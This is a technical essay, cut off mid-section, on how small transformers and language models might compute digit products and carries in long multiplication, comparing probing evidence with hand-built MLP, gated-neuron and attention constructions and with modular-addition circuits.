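Even a real interaction may have nothing to do with learned multiplication, because any non-linear network mixes its inputs to some extent. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Linear classifiers then tried to read the leading digit of the result in base 8:

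| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on the leading digit |
| --- | --- |
| The input digits, one entry per value and position | 60.7% |
| An untrained encoder with random weights | 85.2% |
| The trained encoder after 2,000 steps | 93.9% |
| The trained encoder after 160,000 steps | 99.5% |

The first row is an additive baseline. An untrained network beats it by 24 points, so anyone who had checked only that baseline would have taken a score of 85% as evidence of a learned interaction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that probing and several other methods can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and calls for tests against explicit alternative hypotheses.

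Interactions can also arise as a by-product in trained models. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, participants tried to explain why linear probes can read the exclusive or of two seemingly unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of the features is true. One participant suggested that when two features share an attention head, the head has to divide its attention between them, so its output for each feature changes slightly when the other is present. Another noted that a probe gets about 75% on exclusive or by computing "or". A linear readout can get three of the four cases right, so 75% is the additive baseline for this problem, well above the 50% expected by chance.

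Kumar and colleagues apply a related standard to addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Using linear methods, they detected the quantity they were looking for in 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity. They then fitted geometric shapes to the vectors, removed the directions of related quantities such as the operand digits, and fitted the shapes again. They classed a shape as inherited from the related quantities unless the evidence for it grew after the removal. By this rule, the shape was inherited in 81% of 1,330 tests. A representation that is the sum of its related representations counts as inherited, so an additive code would not count as a representation of the product.

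Their test is broader than a test for interaction, and an inherited shape does not mean that the network failed to multiply. The units digit of the answer came out as inherited every time, which they expected because the product of the two units digits determines it.

The additive control also applies to column totals. In column 2 of a long multiplication, no digit appears in more than one of the three digit products, so an additive function of the operand digits again explains 83% of the variance of their sum. It explains about 85% of the variance of the column total ĉ_2, which includes the carry, with a mean absolute error of about 11. Bai and colleagues probed for column totals in the second layer, between attention and the MLP, and found a much smaller error in the successful network than in the ordinary one. This shows that the successful network's vectors hold more of the relevant information,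 but the error for ĉ_2 would have to be clearly below 11 to show that they already hold products.

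## Which layer forms the product

Computing the carry in each column of long multiplication usually involves dividing by 10 and rounding down, and the rounding is a non-linear step. A model that writes the lowest digit first can avoid the rounding by using the digits it has already written.

### The carry as a weighted sum

The column total ĉ_k equals the digit written in that column plus ten times the carry that leaves it, c_k + 10r_k. It also equals s_k + r_(k−1). Setting the two equal gives

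r_k = (s_k − c_k + r_(k−1)) / 10

and applying this to one column after another, down to column 0, gives the carry into column k:

r_(k−1) = Σ_(m<k) (s_m − c_m)·10^(m−k)

For 38 × 47, the first two column sums are 56 and 53 and the first two written digits are 6 and 8. The carry into column 2 is therefore (56 − 6)/100 + (53 − 8)/10 = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, the same as in the school method.

The formula only multiplies column sums and written digits by fixed numbers and adds the results, so the column total is a linear function of the digit products and the written digits. The two remaining steps, multiplying a pair of digits and converting a column total to an output digit, are non-linear.

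The formula may also explain why Bai and colleagues found no clear route for the pair a_0 b_0 in the attention tree for c_2. This product contributes only (s_0 − c_0)/100, a tenth of the carry out of column 0, which lies between 0 and 0.8. A network that used a constant 0.4 instead would be off by at most 0.4. Since the column total is a whole number, rounding to the nearest whole number would still give the right answer. The network can do without a_0 b_0 here because the digit c_1 already reflects the carry out of column 0.

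The second-layer heads also split the cache sites for c_2 in a way that fits the formula. Head 3 attends to b_0 and b_2, which hold digit pairs from column 2, while head 4 attends to b_3 and c_0, which hold pairs from column 1. Column 1 should count for a tenth as much as column 2, which is easy to arrange if each column has its own head.

None of this proves that the network uses the formula. Overwriting a digit that the model has already written could test this. In 38 × 47, changing c_1 from 8 to 3 raises the formula's carry into column 2 from 5 to 5.5, whereas a carry computed from the operands alone stays at 5.

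A model that writes the highest digit first has no lower digits to subtract. It can still add up the digit products with the same weights, but the result is too high by up to 1 (17.86 instead of 17 in column 2 of the example), so the model has to round down. The models of Satariyan and colleagues write digits in this order. The models' remaining errors are mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one. A slightly inaccurate carry would produce such errors, but Satariyan and colleagues note that a small error in the model's circular code for digits would too.

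### What is left when the products are given

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* shows how easy the linear part can be. Its 321-parameter network is a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates its value by the same rule, using only its neighbours. The numbers are binary, and the cell in row i and column j starts with the product a_i b_j. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, so all products with the same i + j end up in the same cell. A first-column cell with value v keeps v mod 2 and passes ⌊v/2⌋ to the next row as a carry.

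The network learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits.

However, the design supplies both non-linear steps as inputs. The network receives the digit products and, for each cell, cos(πv), which is 1 for even v and −1 for odd v. This makes v mod 2 a linear function of the inputs. The carry is then (v − v mod 2)/2, the binary version of the formula above.

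Five other architectures, including a transformer with 6,625 parameters, learned the single-step rule perfectly from the same inputs but failed when they had to apply it many times in a row, so their failure is also unrelated to forming digit products.

### The column total halfway through layer 2

Bai and colleagues fitted their probe for the column total to the residual stream between second-layer attention and the second MLP, when only one MLP has contributed to it. They fitted one weight vector for each k from 2 to 6, at the position where the network predicts c_k. The fit was much better in the successful network than in the ordinary one.

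The column total also served as a training signal. A linear readout on the output of each of two second-layer heads was trained to predict ĉ_k for all eight output digits. The training loss was the usual next-token loss plus a constant times the squared error of these predictions. The network trained this way reached 99% accuracy. It learned c_0, c_1 and c_7 first and c_5 last.

These readouts are more restrictive than the probe because each one uses the output of a single head instead of the whole residual stream. If a readout is accurate, its head must have fetched everything that goes into the column total.

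The resulting network has an attention tree much like the original one, but one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the relevant operand digits at once. A transformer position can only use tokens up to and including its own, and the digits of a come before those of b, so the vectors this head reads from the positions of a depend on a alone and can't include products. Any products it reads must come from the position of b_0 or later.

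The experiment shows that the column total is a useful intermediate target for a network of this size, but not that the network trained with implicit chain of thought works the same way. Bai and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as similar but not necessarily identical.

### Tracing the products back to the first MLP

The probe result suggests where the products come from. The argument has five steps:

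1. A linear function of the residual stream halfway through layer 2 gives the column total.
2. The second-layer heads wrote to this stream just before. With fixed attention weights, they only add up linear functions of the vectors they fetch.
3. The column total is therefore a sum of linear functions of the vectors that left layer 1.
4. If those vectors held only additive codes, this sum would be a function of each digit separately, added together. A column total does not have this form, because digit products have interaction terms.
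5. Some vectors must therefore contain interaction terms by the end of layer 1. First-layer attention with fixed weights can't create them, so the first MLP must have done so.

On this account, the first MLP multiplies the digits at the cache sites, and second-layer attention collects the results. For example, the site b_2 receives the pairs (a_1, b_1) and (a_0, b_2), which both belong to column 2, so the MLP could write a_1 b_1 + a_0 b_2 as one number instead of writing each product separately.

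Multiplying early also avoids a practical problem. If the second layer added up digit codes before they were multiplied, the sum might not preserve which digits belong together. For example, 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 is 14 and 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 is 10, but both use the same digits from each operand. The network could also avoid this problem by giving each digit its own direction.

This is still an inference, because Bai and colleagues analyse the output weights of the last MLP but report no analysis of the first one. The UChicago Data Science Institute's summary, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, presents it as a finding that the early layers compute digit products and store them for later.

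The first step is the weakest, because the probe may not have recovered the column total accurately. In column 2, always guessing the average gives a mean absolute error of about 30, and an additive function of the operand digits cuts this to about 11. A network that had gathered all the right digits but not multiplied them could therefore do much better on this probe than one that was missing some of the digits.

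If the probe's success is mostly additive, the last MLP could be doing the multiplication. It receives the same vector that the probe reads and already has to turn it into an output digit, so it might form the products in the same computation.

The argument also assumes that attention weights do not depend on the digits. If they do, attention in either layer could create an interaction between the digits without an MLP. Averaged attention maps can fail to show this dependence. One could test for it by freezing every attention weight at its average for that position and checking whether the network still multiplies correctly.

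Layer normalisation is another possible source, because its divisor depends on both digits at once. For a cache-site vector αv(a) + (1 − α)v(b), the squared length, which affects the divisor, contains the term

2α(1 − α) v(a)·v(b)

If v(n) has a component that grows in proportion to n, this term contains the product ab. The effect is probably small, because the divisor is a single number that rescales the whole vector. Replacing the divisor with its average would show whether the effect matters.

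### Evidence from one-layer models

A one-layer network has only one MLP, so there are fewer places where it could multiply. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained such networks to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. With three attention heads and the lowest digit first, the network got 99.3% of answers right. Unless its attention weights do the multiplying, its single MLP must compute the output digit from the operand digits. Forming a product and reducing it to its last digit therefore don't require separate layers.

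The same type of network failed when it had to add several products in one column. Qiu and colleagues tested multipliers in which only the first and last of the five digits could differ from zero. Most columns then contain a single digit product, but column 4 contains two, a_4 b_0 and a_0 b_4. The accuracy for each output digit was:

| Output digit | Digit products in its column | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
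| c_0 to c_3 | 1 | 99.9–100% |
| c_4 | 2 | 34.4% |
| c_5 | 1, plus the carry from column 4 | 42.5% |
| c_6 | 1 | 96.2% |

The network handled single products easily but had difficulty when it had to add two products to find the output digit.

Accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers, again with the lowest digit first, rose from 0% with one layer to 33.6% with two and 97.4% with four. Qiu and colleagues had also raised the share of easy problems in the training data for these deeper networks. The pattern is consistent with one layer forming products and a later one adding them up. But accuracy after training only shows what a network learned, which can be far less than its architecture allows, as it was for the ordinary model of Bai and colleagues.

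Qiu and colleagues also tracked the order in which the one-layer network learned, by sorting the training examples by what each output digit requires and plotting the loss for each group. The loss fell first for digits that need only a product, with no carry. It fell next for products that generate a carry and for the carry itself. For digits that have to include an incoming carry, it fell only after a plateau, and it fell last for those that also pass a carry on.

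In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues found much the same order. They also saw similar attention patterns with other random seeds and optimisers, and with 10- and 15-digit numbers.

These curves are good evidence that the networks learn digit products early. They provide little evidence of how the networks produce them, because the task almost requires a network to learn products before carries. A network can't reliably add a carry to a product that it gets wrong. A network that memorised all 100 digit pairs and one that found a formula could produce the same curves.

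The 2026 paper also replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss on examples that need only a product. The loss was close to zero with all heads intact, and rose to 0.3 without head 0, 0.6 without head 1 and 5.6 without head 2. Qiu and colleagues conclude that head 2 is the key to multiplying digits, but the same result would follow if head 2 only delivered the digits to the MLP. Their 2024 paper describes the MLP as the place where the network combines information from the heads, although neither paper analyses what happens inside it.

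### A test at the cache sites

Patching a whole vector has a similar limitation. The carry into column 1 depends only on a_0 b_0. In the six-layer models of Satariyan and colleagues, replacing the vector at the position that predicts this column's digit had almost its full effect when done after the second layer, switching the digit to the value implied by the donor's carry in about 78% of cases. The model may have multiplied a_0 and b_0 by then, but the replacement vector might instead contain the donor's two digits, still unmultiplied, which later layers could multiply.

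To find out which layer multiplies, one has to measure the interaction term itself. The cache site b_0 in the network of Bai and colleagues is a good place to start because the first-layer heads read only one pair there, a_2 and b_0. A linear probe that also receives both digits as inputs could look for the interaction term before and after the first MLP:

| Before the first MLP | After the first MLP | Likely origin of the product |
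| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | Present | First MLP |
| Present | Present | First-layer attention, at least in part |
| Absent | Absent | Second layer |

This probe needs the usual controls, unseen digit pairs and an untrained copy of the network.

Even a positive result would not show whether the network uses the product. One test would be to replace the first MLP's output at b_0 with its best additive approximation, a sum of one vector for a_2 and one for b_0. For the digits 7 and 8, this lowers a linear readout of the product from 56 to 47.25. If second-layer attention collects the product from this site, the column total for c_2 should drop by 8.75, and the model should usually write a different digit. If the product comes from somewhere else, the answer should stay the same.

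In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) use a more targeted intervention on addition and subtraction. They searched the 3,840-dimensional residual stream of Gemma4-12B for a small subspace that controls the answer. Swapping 22 dimensions between two problems made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem appeared as text or as an image. A similar search at b_0 might find a subspace that carries a_2 b_0. Changing only that subspace would then test whether c_2 changes as the arithmetic predicts.

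## Ways an MLP or attention could compute the product

If the first MLP multiplies the digits at the cache sites, its neurons have to create an interaction that is missing from their inputs. On an additive code for the digits a and b, the output of an ordinary neuron with activation function σ is

σ(f(a) + g(b))

for some functions f and g, so any interaction comes from σ. Two other parts of a transformer can multiply more directly: the gated neurons in many current language models, and attention heads whose weights depend on the digits.

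The calculations below leave out the division in layer normalisation.

### Squaring the sum

A network that can square numbers can also multiply them:

ab = ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²]

Only (a + b)² depends on both digits. A linear readout of the digit codes can supply the other two squares if the digit vectors allow it, so the MLP only has to square n = a + b. ReLU neurons can do this exactly for digits:

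n² = n + 2[ReLU(n − 1) + ReLU(n − 2) + … + ReLU(n − 17)]

When n rises by 1, its square rises by 2n + 1. The right side of the formula rises by the same amount, because the first term adds 1 and each of the n neurons with a threshold of at most n adds 2. The formula therefore holds for every sum from 0 to 18, using 17 neurons.

For 7 × 8, n is 15. Fourteen neurons are active and their outputs add up to 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105, so n² = 15 + 210 = 225. Subtracting 49 and 64 leaves 112, and half of that is 56. The subtraction can happen after the MLP, because the digit codes are still in the residual stream and a second-layer head can read them together with the MLP's output.

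The encoding has to provide a + b, which isn't guaranteed. In the models of Satariyan and colleagues, the digits lie in order of value on a circle in the first two principal components of their embeddings. If they are evenly spaced, the best linear function of those two components explains only 63% of the variance in the digit's value, because 9 lies next to 0. Other dimensions would have to supply the rest.

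Squaring takes more neurons when the attention weights are unequal. A head with α = 3/4 provides 3a + b, up to a constant factor. This ranges from 0 to 36, so squaring it takes 35 neurons. The result is 9a² + 6ab + b². Subtracting the squared terms is also harder, because a linear readout of this head alone weights the two digits 3 to 1, while the subtraction requires weights of 9 to 1 on their squares. At the cache site b_0, the digit's own embedding is still in the residual stream and could make up the difference.

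A network needs far fewer neurons if some error is acceptable. The best sum of a function of a and a function of b predicts the product with an R² of 0.83, and adding one neuron, ReLU(a + b − 9), raises this to 0.98. The combination gives 56.4 for 7 × 8, but 14.0 for 4 × 5. Even a probe with an R² of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the network has the whole multiplication table.

The neurons could also take log a + log b as their input. The product increases with this sum, so ReLU neurons can interpolate between the 36 non-zero products, using one neuron for each. For 7 and 8, the sum is 4.0254 and the interpolated function equals 56. The digit 0 again needs a large negative number in place of its logarithm. The discrete logarithm is the counterpart in modular arithmetic, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) identifies it in a one-layer transformer.

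### Smooth activation functions

Many transformers use the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Near zero, a smooth function σ is approximately σ_0 + σ_1 z + σ_2 z²/2, so every neuron already contains a small square. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, combine four neurons so that the other terms cancel:

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ_2)

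This works for any smooth σ that isn't linear, because a bias can shift the input to a point where the second derivative σ_2 is not zero. The approximation improves as u and v shrink, so the network has to scale the digits down first and then scale the result back up.

With GELU neurons and digits divided by 10, the formula gives 40.5 for 7 × 8. Dividing by 100 instead gives 55.8, and the results round to the correct product for all 100 digit pairs, but the output weights have to be about 3,100. If 4.5 is first subtracted from each digit, dividing by 25 is enough, and the output weights are only about 200. For 7 × 8, the four neurons then approximate the interaction term as 8.66, and adding the additive part of 47.25 gives 55.91.

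For the GELU, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) gives a formula with three neurons:

xy ≈ √(π/2) [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)]

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) bounds the GELU formula's error by ¼(|x| + |y|)³. If the digits are divided by 100 and the result is scaled back up, the formula gives 55.6 for 7 × 8. The second and third neurons each depend on only one digit, so a linear readout of the digit codes could replace them, leaving a single GELU neuron to do all the multiplying.

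*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that four GELU neurons can multiply to any accuracy, with weights that grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for four neurons with the SiLU, another smooth activation function. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary training can't reach arbitrarily large weights. They still expect a reasonable approximation at moderate scales.

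### Looking up the answer

An MLP can also produce the product without any arithmetic. Let [a = 7] be 1 if a is 7 and 0 otherwise. Then the neuron

ReLU([a = 7] + [b = 8] − 1)

is active only for 7 × 8, and its output vector can represent 56 in whatever form later layers need. A hundred such neurons cover the whole multiplication table. The encoding has to let each neuron pick out one value of each operand, but it doesn't have to represent the size of the digits.

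One neuron for each of the 37 different products isn't enough. Suppose an ungated neuron is active for both 3 × 8 and 4 × 6. Then, with the bias included in f, f(3) + g(8) and f(4) + g(6) are both positive, and so is their sum. The same four terms make up f(3) + g(6) and f(4) + g(8), so at least one of these is also positive. The neuron is therefore also active for 3 × 6 = 18 or 4 × 8 = 32.

Ignoring the order of the digits causes the same kind of error, but here other neurons can correct it. A neuron that responds to both 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 can use the input f(a) + f(b) − 1, where f is 1 for the digits 7 and 8 and 0 for all others. This neuron is equally active for 7 × 7 and 8 × 8. The network can use 45 such neurons, one for each pair of different digits, and correct their errors with 10 more, each of which responds only to one pair of equal digits.

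For 7 × 8, only the neuron for that pair is active, and its output weight is 56. For 7 × 7, all nine neurons that pair 7 with another digit are active and contribute 266 in total, so the neuron for 7 × 7 needs an output weight of −217 to bring the sum down to 49. With these corrections, 55 neurons are enough, and the code doesn't need to show which digit came from which operand.

The computation can also be spread across more neurons. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, BorisTheBrave (2025) trained small networks on tables of random bits. Each network added the embeddings of two tokens and passed the sum through one layer of ReLU neurons. BorisTheBrave treats each neuron's activity as a table indexed by the two tokens. The network reproduces the target by summing these tables, weighted by the neurons' output weights. The networks stored about two bits per parameter, but the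 best hand-made construction stored only 1.58, so he couldn't fully explain how the networks stored that much.

For multiplication, four shared neurons are enough. Let s_k(a) be 1 if k appears when a is written as a sum of different numbers from 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 0 otherwise. Then

h_k = ReLU(b − 9 + 9s_k(a))
ab = h_1 + 2h_2 + 4h_4 + 8h_8

The neuron h_k outputs b if s_k(a) is 1. Otherwise its input is at most zero, so it outputs 0. Since 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, the outputs for 7 × 8 are 8, 8, 8 and 0. Weighting them by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adding gives 8 + 16 + 32 = 56.

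This requires separate readouts of the two digits, which a single head with fixed weights doesn't provide. The cache site b_0 could provide them, because the head writes a code for both digits next to the embedding of b_0. There is no obvious reason why training would produce binary numbers, but the example shows how small a lookup can be when each neuron is used for many pairs.

### Lookups in a language model

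In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B does a similar lookup, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The first two attention layers add together vectors for the first name and surname at the last token of the name. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a representation of the sport. These five MLPs alone gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

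Like multiplication, the task requires an interaction between the inputs, here the first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this doesn't mean that someone called Michael Duncan did. If a neuron's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two names, and the neuron is active for both players, then it must also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, by the same argument as for 3 × 8 and 4 × 6.

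The Google DeepMind team first tested a simple account of how the MLPs cope with this. Each neuron would detect a set of names directly from the summed vectors, like the digit neurons above, and the errors of different neurons would cancel. The team measured each neuron's interaction before and after the GELU with a version of the second difference:

E(both names) − E(only the first name) − E(only the surname) + E(neither)

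Here E is the average activity. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total came from interactions created at the GELUs and passed directly to an attention head that extracts the sport. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs also reduced performance significantly. Much of the lookup therefore happens over several layers in sequence.

In the second account, early MLPs scramble the summed vectors so that names with a shared part no longer have similar vectors, and later MLPs look up the scrambled result. The MLP outputs lost 60–70% of the additive structure, compared with 20–40% after the team shuffled the weights. But a linear probe could already predict the sport from early layers better than chance, which a purely random scramble would not allow. The team concluded that the account is false in its strong form but may be partly right.

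A later Google DeepMind post argues that a lookup may have no interpretable intermediate steps. If the facts are arbitrary, no general property of the inputs helps predict the answer. Any finite lookup network is then a sum of tables, one for each neuron, and training fits these tables only to add up to the right answer, so there may be nothing else to discover about them. The team's toy networks for pairs of integers with arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret.

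I don't think this argument carries over fully to multiplication, because products aren't arbitrary. An estimate based only on the sizes of the digits gives 47.25 for 7 × 8, so a network would only have to memorise a correction of 8.75. The post calls this intermediate case memorisation with rules of thumb, and predicts that researchers will find interpretable features for the rules but not for the exceptions. A multiplication table also has an exact rule, which a network might or might not learn.

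One way to find out would be to train the network without any problem that involves the digit product 7 × 8, then test it on those problems. Squaring would still give 56 if the network had learned to read the two digits from other pairs. A lookup with a separate neuron for each pair would fail, because training would never have set the output of the neuron for 7 × 8.

### Gated neurons

A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the results. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes SwiGLU, the version in Llama and OLMo models:

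output = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

Swish(z) is another name for the SiLU, z / (1 + e^(−z)). Gemma models use the GELU in its place. Since Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, two SwiGLU neurons can multiply exactly:

ab = Swish(a) · b − Swish(−a) · b

For 7 × 8, the first term is 55.95 and the second adds 0.05. Because digits are never negative, a single neuron is almost as accurate. Swish(10a)/10 is very close to a for every digit, so multiplying it by b gives every product to within 0.001. The encoding must provide each digit's value separately.

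Satariyan and colleagues' models have 704 SwiGLU neurons in each layer, more than enough for this solution, but the researchers did not examine individual neurons.

Without the activation function, the gate becomes a bilinear layer, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to analyse from its weights alone. If w and v are a neuron's two input vectors, its output is

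(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

Adding up these matrices for all neurons, weighted by their effect on a chosen output, gives one symmetric matrix Q. Its eigenvectors then express that output as a weighted sum of squares. For an output equal to ab, the decomposition is

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)², which for 7 × 8 is 56.25 − 0.25. Gating and squaring are therefore two descriptions of the same computation in a bilinear layer. The layer can also use a code that provides a + b but not a − b. One neuron with a + b as both inputs gives 225, and subtracting a² = 49 and b² = 64, which the digit codes supply, leaves 112, twice the product.

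On the head output αv(a) + (1 − α)v(b), everything that a bilinear layer contributes to the interaction comes from

2α(1 − α) v(a)ᵀ Q v(b)

Researchers could calculate this for all 100 digit pairs without running the network. Pearce and colleagues recovered a known rule in a comparable way, though they did not study long multiplication. Their network labelled images by their similarity to a target image or its negative, and one dominant eigenvector contained the target.

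Bilinear layers outperform ordinary ReLU layers in language modelling and come close to SwiGLU, so it would be reasonable to try one in a multiplication network. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to close the remaining gap while keeping the weights readable. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the analysis to attention and whole transformers, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies it to internal representations. However, we still couldn't infer from a result for a bilinear network what a network with GELU neurons does.

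### Attention weights that depend on a digit

An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight. If the weight depends on b and the vector depends on a, the head's output contains their product, without an MLP.

Suppose that a head at the position of b can attend to the token for a or to a neutral token, such as the multiplication sign, whose fetched vector is zero. Let the attention score of the neutral token be 0 and that of the token for a be

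s(b) = log(b / (10 − b))

The softmax then puts a weight of b/10 on a. If the fetched vector has length a along some direction, the output along that direction is ab/10. For a = 7 and b = 8, the score is log 4 = 1.386, the weight is 0.8, and the output is 5.6, a tenth of the product. The score for b = 0 should be minus infinity, but −10 is close enough.

This construction needs one head and no neurons. The query at b has to contain s(b), an unusual function of the digit, and the key at a must not depend on a. The weight on a would average 0.45 over many problems, and fixing it at that value would lower the result for 7 × 8 from 56 to 31.5.

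The heads Bai and colleagues plotted probably don't work this way. With weights of b/10, the ten points for different values of a would spread out as b increases and collapse to a single point at b = 0. The plots show nested clusters in which the same arrangement repeats. Heads they didn't plot could still use such weights.

### What the neurons would look like

These solutions should produce different patterns of neuron activity. To compare them, researchers could record each neuron at the cache site b_0, which receives only one digit pair, and plot its activity as a 10 × 10 heatmap, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b.

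| Construction | Neurons | Heatmap of one neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU squares | 17 | Bands of constant a + b, silent below a threshold |
| GELU squares | 1 to 4 | Nearly a flat slope, with slight curvature across bands of constant a + b or a − b |
| Sum of logarithms | 36 | Curves of constant ab, silent below a threshold |
| One neuron per pair | 100 | A single active cell |
| One neuron per unordered pair | 55 | Four cells, or one for equal digits |
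| Binary switches | 4 | Whole rows on or off, with activity rising from left to right in active rows |
| SwiGLU gate | 1 or 2 | Curves of constant ab |
| Attention weights | 0 | Product pattern already present in the neuron's input |

Unequal attention weights would tilt the bands in the first row. With α = 3/4, each band would follow a line of constant 3a + b. The GELU solution's interaction is hard to see in the raw heatmap, but subtracting the best additive fit first would make it clearer.

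Curves of constant ab could come from either a gate or a sum of logarithms. The neuron's input distinguishes the two. For an ordinary neuron reading an additive code, the input is f(a) + g(b), so in a table of inputs by a and b, every row has the same shape, shifted up or down. If the input already shows an interaction between a and b, attention or layer normalisation must have created it. The Google DeepMind team made the same before-and-after comparison for athletes' names.

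A gated neuron can also produce a pattern that an ungated ReLU neuron with an additive input cannot. For example, a bilinear neuron that multiplies a − 4.5 by b − 4.5 is positive for 0 × 0 and 9 × 9 but negative for 0 × 9 and 9 × 0. If the ungated neuron is active for 0 × 0 and 9 × 9, it must also be active for at least one of the other two pairs.

Blocks of active cells are harder to interpret. They could belong to a lookup spread across several neurons, or to the heuristic neurons that earlier studies found in large language models, which respond to ranges of operands. They can also reflect a property of the numbers themselves. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 165 learned embeddings that group numbers by the factors they share with 165. Within the larger groups, a few Fourier features account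 for over 94% of the variation. A neuron that reads such embeddings could show blocks with a periodic pattern inside, which is very different from a memorised table. Fourier features also make it possible to multiply by rotation.

Single neurons may not show a clear pattern, especially in gated networks. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained gated networks on modular addition and found structure that was spread over many neurons. A measure of how strongly activity concentrates on particular Fourier features was only 0.17 for single neurons but 0.48 for the layer's leading principal component.

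### Which solution does training find?

One GELU neuron, one SwiGLU neuron or one attention head can be enough to multiply two digits, so the number of neurons hardly narrows down which method a transformer uses. It is easier to show that a transformer can compute the product than to predict which method training will find, and a trained network may well combine several.

Hand-made constructions may also be a poor guide to what trained networks do. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes a way to build MLPs that store arbitrary facts. Their capacity is within a factor of 6 to 10 of what trained MLPs achieve, which is far better than earlier constructions, but trained MLPs are still more efficient. A table of 100 digit pairs is so small that a network has little need for efficiency and could use many redundant neurons.

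An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so researchers can measure how much each kind of neuron contributes to the product. They would first find a direction u along which the residual stream at b_0 gives a_2 b_0 after the first MLP. Neuron i contributes its activation times V_i·u, which makes a 10 × 10 table of values, one for each pair of digits. The researchers would then remove the additive part of each table and add up the remainders. If the MLP does all the multiplying, the total must be (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5), or 8.75 for 7 × 8. If most of this total comes from neurons with bands of constant a + b, the network multiplies mainly by squaring.

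## What modular arithmetic shows about readout

Researchers have already done this kind of neuron-by-neuron accounting for addition modulo a prime. Modular addition keeps only the remainder, so 40 + 30 is 11 modulo 59. Small transformers learn such tasks perfectly, and the answer is a single token, so there are no columns or carries. The model still has to compute the result from two operands held in one vector.

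### Adding by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo a prime. "Grokking" means that such a network first memorises the training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones.

The network's embedding places numbers on circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency k, and the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. Adding 1 to a rotates the point by the angle w, and p such steps return it to the start, which matches the way numbers wrap around modulo p. The network uses only a few frequencies.

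To add b, it has to turn the point for a by the angle wb:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Every term on the right is a function of a times a function of b. Representing a + b as a point on a circle therefore introduces an interaction term that the ordinary sum doesn't have. This means modular addition poses the same problem for an additive code as a digit product does.

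The last step is linear. As Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, set out, the logit of a candidate answer c is a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This score is largest when c is the right answer. One frequency alone gives a very flat peak. Modulo 59 with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. One trained network uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. With equal weights on these four, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 1.9.

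### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They also found a second method, Pizza, in transformers whose attention weights can't vary with the input.

With constant attention, each operand gets a weight of 1/2, and attention simply averages the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)
½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

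This is the additive code from the earlier sections with α = 1/2. The average is the midpoint between the two points, and its direction gives half the sum. On a clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5. Doubling this gives 15, which is 3 o'clock, the right answer modulo 12. For some pairs, the midpoint's direction is half a turn away from half the sum, but doubling the angle makes this a full turn, which doesn't change the answer.

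The MLP has to do the doubling. The logit of c then becomes, at each frequency,

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

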